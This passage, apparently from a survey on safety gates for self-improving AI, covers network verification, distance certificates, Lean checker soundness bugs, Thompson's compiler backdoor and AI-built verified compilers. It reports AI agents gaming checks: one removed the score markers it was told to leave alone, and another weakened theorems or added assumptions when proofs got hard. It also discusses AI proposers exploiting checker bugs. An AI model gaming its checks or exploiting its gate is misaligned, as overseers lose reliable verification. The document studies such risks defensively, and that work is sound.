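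These ranges can be much too wide. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. Good verifiers track how values are related and split a problem into smaller cases when the ranges are still too wide.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Two researchers had Claude Code write it over two months.

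The networks varied enormously in size, and so did the properties.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to a given image, from one pixel to all of them, don't change its label |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel of a given image by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change its label |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
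| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid for every state in a bounded space |

The largest network had the narrowest kind of property, since each proof covers only one photograph. The proofs that cover every state of a machine involved networks with a few thousand parameters. The vision transformers, which are the closest of these networks to language models in design, had only two or three layers.

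Training a network to be robust makes proofs easier but can greatly reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 57% of the images correctly. The verifier could prove that the network was both correct and robust on 35% of the images.

#### Why language models are harder

Text has no obvious equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) adds that approximation errors build up across a language model's attention layers until the calculated ranges are too wide to be informative.

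One benchmark in the competition avoids this problem by using a separate model to convert sentences into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the lists for a sentence and several rewordings of it. However, other rewordings may fall outside the box.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), these techniques still work only for small networks, although verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters may become feasible. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method aimed at large GPT models, so the competition's results may understate what is possible.

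Other researchers prove weaker or narrower guarantees about language models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks to bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs instead of proving that they never occur. *Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, which systematically explores the texts a model could generate. BEAVER handles rules that stay broken once a text breaks them, such as "never print this password".

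#### Checking again after each update

A verification result holds only for the network weights that were checked, so a gate has to run the verifier again after every update. This is practical for small controllers. The competition allowed about two minutes for each of the 186 collision-avoidance problems, or six hours in total. A gate would have to reject any update that the verifier could not check in time.

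Verifiers can make mistakes. One of the better programs returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses a related problem by defining networks inside Lean, so that the running program and the proofs about it use the same definition.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

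Running a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but there are usually far too many inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how networks work to find shorter proofs. They trained small transformers to return the largest of several numbers. Even with four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs.

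These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. A proof can therefore compare how much attention different numbers receive and bound the effect of everything else on the answer, without trying every combination.

The researchers applied 102 proof strategies to 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was that many small parts of the weights followed no pattern anyone could explain. A short proof has to assume that each of these parts affects the answer in the worst possible way, and the assumed errors add up.

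Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation of how these networks work let them compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy three times faster than trying every input. This minimum was at least 95% for 45% of the networks.

One proof strategy could work on many separately trained networks, which is encouraging for a system that keeps training. If an update leaves the network's method the same, the gate can recalculate the guarantee from the new weights. If the method changes, the calculation is still valid but will probably guarantee very little, and someone has to find a new explanation. These proofs are also for tasks where every question has a known right answer, unlike most uses of a language model.

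### Staying close to a version known to be safe

A gate might avoid analysing each new network from scratch if it could show that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, presents a theory of such gates and argues that they can do something that trained classifiers can't. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests the theory.

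#### Bounded risk and unbounded acceptance

At step *n*, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if the change is unsafe, and let *a*ₙ be the probability that it accepts a change if the change is safe. Scrivens wants a gate to meet two conditions:

Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ *a*ₙ = ∞.

The condition on δₙ keeps the total risk finite, as the lifetime error budget did for statistical tests. The condition on *a*ₙ means the gate keeps accepting safe changes indefinitely. This second condition counts every safe change, including useless ones, although Scrivens describes the changes as improvements.

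If safe and unsafe changes look similar to a classifier, then

*a*ₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, where 0 < β < 1.

The constants C and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap. Suppose β is 2/3 and the designers reduce δₙ in proportion to 1/*n*². Then *a*ₙ must shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*^(4/3), whose sum over *n* is finite, so the classifier eventually accepts almost no safe changes.

Scrivens proves this for any risk limit of the form *c*/*n*ᵖ with *p* > 1. A limit that falls more slowly, such as 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²), may allow a classifier to meet both conditions. Even then, the number of safe changes it accepts grows very slowly.

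#### Where 87 and 500,000 come from

Scrivens calculates that a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes in a million steps, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier. The figure of 87 assumes that the classifier scores every change, and that scores average 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes a total risk budget of 1, which allows one unsafe change in a million to pass. To stay within that budget, the classifier can accept only changes that score at least 4.75, and only about 87 in a million safe changes do.

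This budget isn't very strict. If all million proposals were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 63%. The assumed separation between the averages is also large. Scrivens measured only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated robots, and at 0.09 the same formula gives a ceiling of about 1.5 accepted changes.

Scrivens reached the 500,000 figure by choosing smaller changes. The verifier accepts any change that leaves the weights within a certain distance of a safe version, and Scrivens picks a step size at which about half the proposals fall within that distance. For a simulated robot controller with 240 weights, this step size was about 30 times smaller than the one used to test the classifiers. At the classifiers' step size, the verifier accepted none of 200 proposals, and its expected acceptance rate was below one in a million. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable,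 because the gates were tested on different proposals.

The theory also distinguishes classifiers from verifiers, when the relevant difference is whether a gate has reliable information about a safe region. A proof is one way to get that information. The theorem about classifiers assumes that unsafe changes can occur wherever safe ones can. The verifier's distance check is itself a yes-or-no rule, and it works because there are no unsafe changes near the safe version. A classifier that knew the safe distance could apply the same rule.

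#### How the distance check works

Suppose a robot controller with weights θ₀ never comes closer to an obstacle than a margin *m* in a fixed set of test scenarios. Suppose also that changing the weights by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most L · *d*. Then the gate can accept any weights θ with

‖θ − θ₀‖ < *m*/L,

because the path moves by less than *m* and so can't reach an obstacle. In one experiment, *m* was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the permitted distance was 0.0073. The check took a hundredth of a millisecond, compared with 410 milliseconds for simulating the robot.

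The calculation needs a starting version, θ₀, that is already safe, because *m* is that version's margin. If θ₀ hits an obstacle, it has no margin, and staying close to it doesn't make an update safe. Scrivens found a starting controller by simulating 5,000 random ones and choosing the one with the largest margin. The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios, so an obstacle somewhere else could still cause a crash.

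L also has to be a true upper limit. Scrivens proved limits for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but they were very conservative. For the largest controller, the proven limit was 6,533 and the experimental estimate was 8.5, so the proven safe distance was almost 800 times smaller than the one based on the estimate. The experiment above also used an estimate, and the proven limit for another controller of the same size was about three times as high.

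To move its weights further than a certificate allows, the system has to stop, test its new version fully, and calculate a new margin and a new L. For a simulated robot arm, repeating this ten times raised the average reward by 4.31 points and moved the weights about 17 times as far as the first certificate allowed.

When Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin in one run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm found better movements closer to the obstacles. In another run, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks. This would have been impossible if the margin and the limit L had both been correct, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

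#### What "safe" means in the language-model tests

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The updates changed only 147,456 parameters that had been added to the model. A version counted as safe if its perplexity on new text stayed below 32.6, twice the value after initial training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the test could detect a model that had become much worse at predicting Wikipedia articles, but not one that had started to give instructions for building a bomb.

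All 50 changes within the permitted distance were safe in this sense, as were 92 of 100 larger ones. Scrivens reports that the gate accepts 35.2% of safe changes, or 50 out of 142. This percentage depends on how many test changes were inside and outside the permitted distance, so it does not measure how often real training would produce an acceptable update.

The permitted distance also came from outside the certificate. Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of added parameters, whereas dividing the margin by the estimated L gives about 97. If any of the eight unsafe changes was closer than 97, the estimate of L was too low, and without the cap the gate would have accepted that change.

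A test on the 7.6-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B used a more relevant definition of safety, based on the model's responses to harmful prompts. With ten prompts, the distance check accepted 158 of 200 training steps, and the model passed all 42 full tests. In a second run with 50 prompts, the distance check accepted 151 steps, but the model failed 20 of 49 full tests and was unsafe at the end. The distance check accepted almost the same share of steps in both runs because it doesn't depend on whether the prompts reveal the model's problems.

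The margin is also doubtful here. Scrivens used a margin of 1, as if the model's score could fall from 1 to 0 before the model became unsafe. But in the larger test, one failed prompt, which gave a score of 0.98, already counted as unsafe.

### Measuring alignment without proving it

Other researchers accept that they can't prove much about a large model, so they measure whether its behaviour gets worse. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of self-improvement on 189 tasks. At each cycle, they measured how far its answers had drifted in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical patterns. They also checked whether the answers followed specific rules, such as not inventing facts, and stopped a task if the drift exceeded a threshold.

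Scores rose by 18.3% on programming, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness. The programming and mathematics tasks had no rule violations, but the 63 truthfulness tasks had 170, including 91 fabrications. Average drift on the truthfulness tasks was 0.354, well below the threshold of 0.44, so a low drift score doesn't show that a model has remained truthful. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that stabilized before the last cycle.

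Measurements can reveal problems that nobody knows how to specify exactly, and they work for models too large to verify. But they cover only the versions and questions that people test. A drift threshold set on 18 tasks may not suit a later version that behaves very differently.

For robots, even taking measurements can be dangerous. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring old software doesn't repair a damaged object, and that mistakenly judging an action successful can reinforce a faulty action. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an evaluator outside the system judge any change to the system's checking stage, because a checker that approved its own changes could learn to meet its own standard without getting better.

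### What can be guaranteed after an update

Developers can now guarantee that a system follows any rule that a fixed filter with a safe fallback can enforce, however often the system's weights change. For physical actions, they also need an accurate model of the surroundings. They can guarantee precise properties of small networks if they verify every new version. Certificates based on the distance between versions can reduce that work when the updates are tiny, the starting version is safe, and there is a proven limit on how quickly behaviour can change with distance.

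Formal methods can't yet guarantee that a large language model will remain honest, give good advice or refuse harmful requests after further training. Nobody has a formal definition that captures these properties, and current verifiers can't prove even much simpler properties of networks that large.

One way to use the available guarantees is to give a small verified network the safety-critical job and let the larger model behind it change. The sentence benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers to screen inputs to a larger language system. Retraining the larger system would not affect the proof about the classifier, but harmful requests could still get through if their wording fell outside the boxes the proof covers.

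## What the proof checker itself depends on

If verifiers for neural networks produced proofs, a proof checker could catch the verifiers' mistakes. But a proof checker is also a program, so it can have bugs too. In 2026, AI systems helped find several bugs that let a widely used checker accept proofs of false statements.

An accepted proof means what people think it means only if all of these conditions hold:

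- The checker's code applies the rules of its logic correctly.
- The logic and its axioms don't allow anyone to prove a false statement.
- The formal statement matches what people intended.
- The compiler translated the checker correctly, and any other software the checker relies on also works.
- The hardware ran the checker correctly.
- Any unproved assumptions in the theorem are true.

The logic is probably the safest item on this list. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino) explains that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" exist. Mathematicians have worked with these cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction.

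Unproved assumptions are common in cryptography. Appel's *Modular Verification for Computer Security* describes how he and three colleagues used Coq to verify a widely used program for HMAC, a standard method for confirming that a message came from someone who has a secret key. They proved that an attacker with limited computing power and no key can't distinguish the program's output from random data. The proof assumes that the core of the hash function SHA-256 has a similar property, which nobody knows how to prove. If someone broke SHA-256, the theorem would still be valid, but the messages might no longer be secure.

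Two proofs can also rely on different definitions of the same thing. The seL4 team tried compiling its kernel with CompCert but found the result unsatisfactory, because the seL4 proof defines C in Isabelle, CompCert defines it in Coq, and the two definitions might disagree.

### A backdoor that no source code shows

Reading a checker's source code can't rule out a backdoor in the compiled program. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* retells Ken Thompson's 1984 construction, in which an attacker targets some program, such as the one that checks passwords:

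1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the password program and adds a backdoor to it.
2. The attacker changes the source again so that the compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both changes to it.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting compiler everywhere.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

From then on, the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every new copy of the password program and copies this behavior into every new version of itself. Neither program's source code contains any of the added code. A backdoor added to a proof checker in the same way could make it accept one particular forged proof.

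One defence is to compare builds made with independent compilers, a method David A. Wheeler developed as diverse double-compiling. Let *b* be the suspect compiler and *s* its published source code. Compiling *s* with an unrelated compiler *t* produces a new compiler, *t*(*s*). Its machine code differs from that of *b* because *t* generates code differently. But if *b* matches *s*, both compilers do what *s* describes, so they should produce identical output when they compile *s*. If *b* contains Thompson's backdoor, its output will include the backdoor and the output of *t*(*s*) won't. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and it can fail if *t* contains the same backdoor. A match shows only that *b* corresponds to its source code, which may itself have bugs.

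The other defence is verified compilation to machine code inside a proof assistant, as in CakeML. But an ordinary compiler built the proof assistant, so people still have to trust that compiler.

### The checker bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who also worked on CakeML, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's official checker accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

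skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the explanation by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura. Lean converts some complicated data types into simpler ones before checking them. If a type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared during the conversion, and the checker never examined it. The disproof hid an invalid expression there. Nanoda did examine that expression, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression anyway. Lean's developers published a repair an hour after they received a report of the bug. Kumar can't rule out that the AI model had seen an earlier report of nanoda's bug and combined the two.

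A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and a malicious program could use this bug to make the checker accept any theorem. The usual protection, exporting the proof as plain data and checking it in a separate process, would have stopped Hulin's attack but not Kumar's.

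OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove a false statement, which the September notes of Lean (2026) describe:

- The checker kept a record of expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, even when its direct test would have failed. Its answer therefore depended on which questions had come before. The developers replaced this record with one that stores only the pairs actually tested.
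- When the checker couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed that it wasn't and skipped a safety check. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The checker now rejects such expressions.
- Lean counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit counter. After about two billion references, the counter overflowed, and Lean could free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a false proof. The counter now freezes instead of overflowing.

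The counter bug was in the software that runs the checker, so a perfect set of checking rules would not have prevented it. Lean also relies on an outside library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and older versions of that library had bugs that could lead to false results.

Programs with correctness proofs also depend on this software. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes tests of a compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. A specially made 156-byte file could cause a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime code. Another flaw, in a part of the program that had no specification, let an attacker stop the program from working.

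Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Small, independent and verified checkers

The oldest defence is to keep the checker small. In many proof assistants, only a small core can declare something a theorem, so mistakes in the rest of the system can't produce a false theorem. The core of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is only a few hundred lines long. Lean's is larger, partly because its logic has more complicated data types. The Collatz bug was in that part of the core.

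Using more than one checker also helps, as long as they are independent. The Collatz disproof needed two unrelated bugs to get past two checkers, but the expression that wasn't recognised as a proposition got past both because of essentially the same bug. A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official checker because it copied that part of the design.

A stronger defence is to prove that the checker itself never accepts a false theorem. Several projects have done this, at least in part:

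- Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa, the sequence of increasingly powerful checkers, is sound down to its machine code.
- Candle is a version of HOL Light that its developers verified in HOL4 and compiled with CakeML, so its proof also extends to machine code.
- *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean checker written in Lean, with proofs for parts of it. The work had already uncovered one bug that could let in false proofs.

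*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the bugs found that summer led to a new verified checker. Breitner first had Claude build a program that justified each step of its checking in set theory, but this was too slow for large proofs. The later checker, con-leche, comes with one proof that covers everything it accepts. It still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime because it is a Lean program, and its own correctness proof also needs a checker.

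Con-leche was soon tested on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and nanoda in 28 minutes on 80. Lean4Lean also accepted it. Dozens of people compiled the proof on their own machines and got the same exported file, so a hardware fault is unlikely to explain the result.

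### What "checked in Lean" establishes

Even a perfect checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. A similar mistake could instead make a statement trivial to prove.

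Definitions can also change what familiar symbols mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, used one line to redefine "+" as multiplication and then proved a theorem that Lean displayed as 1 + 0 = 0. The proof was valid and passed Lean's standard checks, because under the new definition the theorem meant 1 × 0 = 0.

The definitions behind a statement can be far too long to read casually. A Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem of algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. In a collection of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 of the Lean files didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

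Xena therefore recommends asking several questions before relying on such a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof. Experts had already examined the statement, which comes from Lean's standard mathematical library. The code compiled, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the exported proof. This is about as strong as evidence for a formal proof gets. A gate for a self-improving system could automate all of these checks except the experts' examination of the statement. If S stays the same from version to version, people need to examine it only once.

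#### Will AI systems exploit the checkers?

A self-improving system that searches for candidates its gate will accept may find a bug in the gate instead of a real proof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, a Lean programmer, bet $256 on a version of this risk. Max expects that within a year, an AI-written Lean proof with a hidden flaw will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max's reasoning is that developers increasingly train models on theorem proving, and such training regularly produces models that cheat.

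Thomas also expects cheating but thinks experts will catch it sooner. An attack on the checker has to still work as plain exported data, which people can inspect with many different tools, and tricks that get past one tool usually look strange in another. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

So far, the evidence that AI agents cheat without being asked is weak. Breitner had not seen one try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. But the bugs of 2026 show that AI systems can find such exploits when asked, and a gate for a self-improving system has to withstand a proposer at least that capable.

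### May a system improve its own checker?

The induction over versions assumed that the same sound gate stays in place. A self-improving system could benefit from changing the gate, since a faster checker lets the system consider more candidates. Three simple policies could govern such changes, and each has a different drawback.

#### Never

The strictest policy bars the system from changing its checker. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a program-evolving agent whose instructions forbid access to the evaluator and define success only by the evaluator's result. Instructions alone are weak protection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent removed the markers its score depended on despite instructions to leave them alone. A verified operating-system kernel would give much stronger protection by isolating the checker.

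If nobody else may change the checker either, its bugs become permanent. A gate that used Lean's official checker from early July 2026 would still accept the Collatz disproof. The gate would also miss later improvements to the checker. Older versions of con-leche declined to check the Riemann proof because they didn't support one of its data types, although they had found no error.

A fixed evaluator causes more trouble when its judgments are learned from data. Luo and colleagues report that in PlayWorld, a robot-learning system, later versions of a controller earned higher rewards in a fixed world model but succeeded less often on the real robot. The world model, which served as the evaluator, was trained to predict what would happen, and the controller had begun to behave in ways the model couldn't predict well. A correct proof checker doesn't go out of date in this way, because whether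 a proof follows the rules doesn't depend on who wrote it or when.

Luo and colleagues recommend updating learned evaluators without changing the task. For example, a sensor that detects whether an object has left the table is enough for a clumsy robot. A better robot may lift the object every time but crush it, so the evaluator then also needs to measure force. They would test each new evaluator on a set of examples that the robot's improvement process can't alter.

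#### Only with a proof in the old checker

Under this policy, as in Milawa, the old checker must accept a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems of the same logic. This allows faster checkers. Many repairs also qualify easily, because a repair that only adds a test doesn't make the new checker accept anything the old one would have rejected.

But the policy offers no protection if the old checker is unsound. Before the July repairs, a malicious program could make Lean's checker accept any theorem, including one stating that a useless replacement checker was correct. The replacement could then approve its own successors, much as Thompson's compiler passes on its backdoor. The old checker also can't approve a replacement that uses a stronger logic, because of the limits on what a system can prove about its successors. And unless the proof extends to machine code, it would miss mistakes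 like the overflowing counter.

#### Only with human approval

People can replace a broken checker, accept new axioms, and reject a change whose proof looks suspicious. Lean's developers handled the Collatz bug this way, and one of them reviewed the repair before it was merged. But relying on people adds delay, and people make mistakes. Lean's developers had also approved the code that contained the bugs. If an AI system rewrote its checker for speed every day, reviewers would probably stop reading the changes carefully.

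The policies work better together. A system could adopt a faster checker with a proof, while people decide on changes to the logic, the axioms and S. The previous checker and some independent ones could keep rechecking accepted proofs, perhaps more slowly and after the fact. If someone finds a bug in the checker, the gate can run the repaired checker on the stored proof for the current version. If that proof passes, the current version has S even if the old checker wrongly accepted some of its predecessors, provided none of them tampered with the gate.

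## Research needed before such guarantees are possible

Proof checkers are among the more mature parts of a gate for self-improving systems. Researchers know much less about how to write correct specifications, how well safeguards last over many versions, and how to bound what learned components do. Chlipala has proposed starting with a research challenge about compilers, where some of these problems are easier.

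### A compiler that searches, improves itself and keeps secrets

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala asks for a compiler that meets three conditions:

- It can compile itself.
- It uses large-scale parallel computing, as deep learning does, to make better decisions about the code it produces.
- It has a formal proof that it meets its functional requirements and any others that turn out to be important, such as not leaking secrets.

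CakeML already compiles itself, and Conoly and colleagues proved that another compiler doesn't introduce timing leaks. The main new element is search, which existing verified compilers do very little of. Chlipala expects self-improving systems to need a lot of it, because designers of complex systems can rarely go straight to a competitive solution. The search has to run in parallel to be practical.

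Chlipala calls the difficulty of working on compilers "just-right". Compilers already exist, so researchers can run experiments instead of speculating about a future superintelligence, with little risk of causing a catastrophe. Decades of work have produced clear definitions of compiler correctness. Yet compilers can fail in ways that resemble the failures AI safety researchers fear, as Thompson's backdoor showed.

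Meeting all three conditions at once is harder than meeting each one separately. Suppose the compiler runs on a shared server and searches for an hour. If another customer's job slows the server down, the compiler examines fewer candidates and may produce different code, which reveals something about the other job. Examining a fixed number of candidates, with a fixed rule for ties, closes this leak. But then a faster compiler finishes sooner without finding better code, so recompiling the compiler soon stops helping. As a compromise, each new version could examine more candidates, with the number based on speed tests that use only public code.

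Chlipala doesn't set a numerical target. A convincing success would be a compiler that produces faster code over several generations through its own search, with a theorem that covers both the parallel search and the leaks. If even current AI systems couldn't write the proof, guarantees for less well-understood software would look very distant. If they could, but the compiler was much slower than ordinary ones, the restrictions would sacrifice too much speed. If someone found a leak that the theorem didn't cover, the flaw would be in the specification.

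Even complete success in the compiler challenge would leave much of the general problem unsolved. A compiler has no open-ended goals, because the source program determines what its output must do, and it doesn't have to understand or advise people. Chlipala's conditions don't require learned weights, and he expects machine learning to play a supporting role at best. A compiler also already has the kind of well-defined interface that Chlipala's plan in *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* still has to create, so the challenge skips the hardest part of that plan.

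### The Basis challenge and the compilers of 2026

A reader of Chlipala's essay pointed to a smaller challenge from Basis, an AI research organisation. The challenge is for AI models to produce a verified compiler, in a case study involving JavaScript and WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run. The reader thought this was beyond the models of the time. Chlipala replied that generating such a compiler, even a fully verified one, should take far less than several days. He wants to replace proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq with tools better suited to AI.

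AI agents built verified compilers in 2026, although they took weeks. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* describes how Claude Code wrote a compiler for a small new language in 34 days, with one researcher supervising. The basic translation to assembly code has a correctness proof. Each optimisation instead has to produce a certificate for every program it changes, and a verified checker rejects the optimisation if the certificate is inadequate. The agent could therefore add a new method of assigning registers within minutes. The same design would suit Chlipala's parallel search, since nobody would have to prove the search correct.

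When a proof became difficult, the agent often tried to weaken the theorem, add assumptions or leave part of the proof unfinished. A self-improving compiler would therefore need a theorem it can't edit.

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a project that fixes its theorem in this way. Paradigm, an investment firm, used AI agents to build part of Solidus, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The verified part translates an intermediate language into Ethereum's machine code. Building it took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, worth about $150,000 at list prices. Nobody at Paradigm read or wrote any of the code, but people had to decide which changes to the specification were acceptable and rescue the proof after agents had spent days on a poor strategy.

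Paradigm then opened the compiler to outside improvement through *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler*, a contest to make the compiled programs cheaper to run. An entry counts only if the original theorem still has a valid proof. This is a public version of the gate, in which anyone can be the proposer. The first version left plenty of room for improvement, since it produced almost three times as much code as the standard compiler. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiler accepts every valid program, so a private set of tests checks for that. Paradigm expects some contestants to find and exploit gaps in the verification.

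The Lean version of CompCert is more capable, but it can't compile its own source directly because it is written in Lean and compiles C. Lean's own compiler produces C code, so the new CompCert might eventually compile a C version of itself. The translation from Lean to C and Lean's runtime would still lack proofs. In Wang and colleagues' 24-hour experiment, GPT-6 Astra searched for improvements from outside the compiler. The best version it found also reduced running time by 6.9% on ten larger benchmark inputs, so the gains weren't limited to small test programs.

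*TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an AI-written operating system and an AI-written compiler that compiles itself. An ordinary compiler built the first copy, and the new compiler then recompiled itself until its output stopped changing. The paper overstates what this shows when it says that the result no longer depends on the original compiler. A backdoor like Thompson's would copy itself into every round, and the output would still stop changing. Such a backdoor is unlikely here, since the older compiler would have had to recognise a program that didn't yet exist, but self-compilation can't rule it out.

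None of these compilers meets all three of Chlipala's conditions. They do suggest that writing the proofs is no longer the main obstacle.

### Finding mistakes in specifications early

The other research depends on having the right specification, because a gate that checks code changes can reliably enforce the wrong one. Paradigm's second contest, Spec Hunt, addresses this problem by awarding points for finding programs that behave differently under Paradigm's formal definition of the Solidity language and under the standard compiler. Software confirms each difference, and an AI agent repairs the definition or refers the case to a person.

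A count of the errors found in a specification doesn't show how many remain. Researchers could estimate this by planting some errors deliberately. If contestants find 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 genuine ones, there were probably about 50 genuine errors, so about 10 remain. This assumes that genuine errors are no harder to find than planted ones. A successful method would predict the number of errors that later turn up in use. If contestants kept finding serious errors at the same rate, the specification wouldn't be ready for a gate.

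Spec Hunt works because it has an existing compiler to compare with. Ye and colleagues similarly use an old program as the specification for a faster one. Their method doesn't yet cover input and output or calls to code outside Lean, and they list requirements weaker than exact equality as a topic for further research.

Some mistakes are in the model of the machine. Axon's compiler once used a processor register that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. The model described only the hardware, so a correctness proof could easily have missed the error. An ordinary test caught it.

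Searching a specification for loopholes also requires capable searchers, because a search by weaker systems would provide little reassurance about a much stronger AI that proposes code changes. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala compares an inexact specification to a wish that a genie grants too literally, and warns of a superintelligence that searches for loopholes.

### Which restrictions are enough

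Once people have a specification, they need to know which updates a gate can judge reliably. Moser and colleagues describe working out which restriction restores which guarantee as a concrete open problem. They suggest studying proposers that can't base their candidates on the gate's decisions, programming languages in which the effect of every permitted update is decidable, and gates with more computing power than the proposer. They have already ruled out giving the gate a memory of earlier decisions as a solution, because it would still misjudge some candidate whatever it remembered.

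Restrictions also have to work when people combine updates. Suppose one update lets an agent save private notes to a shared folder, and another lets a different agent email the folder's contents to customers. Each update is safe alone, but together they can leak the notes. A gate that checks the second update with the first already applied can catch this, but a gate that checks both against the old version and then merges them will miss it. Useful research would identify kinds of updates that are always safe to merge. If all of these were too narrow for real improvements, the gate would have to check the whole system again after each merge.

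#### How much quality can disappear between deep evaluations

Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast the true score can fall between longer evaluations if the proposer adapts to their schedule. Without further restrictions, it can fall sharply in a single update. With six tasks, one update could replace six slow correct answers with one quick correct answer and five wrong ones, which would raise the measured score from 0 to 1 and lower the true score from 6 to 1. If a long evaluation was due next, the proposer could offer a version with two quick correct answers and four slow ones, which would get a perfect true score. The update after that could drop the slow answers again.

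Random timing would make this trick harder. But if each version had a one-in-twenty chance of a long evaluation, a loss would last about 20 versions on average before an evaluation caught it. To limit the damage in the meantime, a useful theorem would have to restrict how much each update can change. If no such restriction left room for useful updates, every version would need the long evaluation.

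### Testing safeguards over many generations

Pu and colleagues identify seven unresolved areas in their October 2026 survey of trustworthy recursive self-improvement, most of which need experiments rather than proofs.

| Area | Unresolved question | Proposed research |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When do requirements that each update meets still hold after the updates are combined and the improvement mechanism changes? | Prove sufficient conditions and look for counterexamples |
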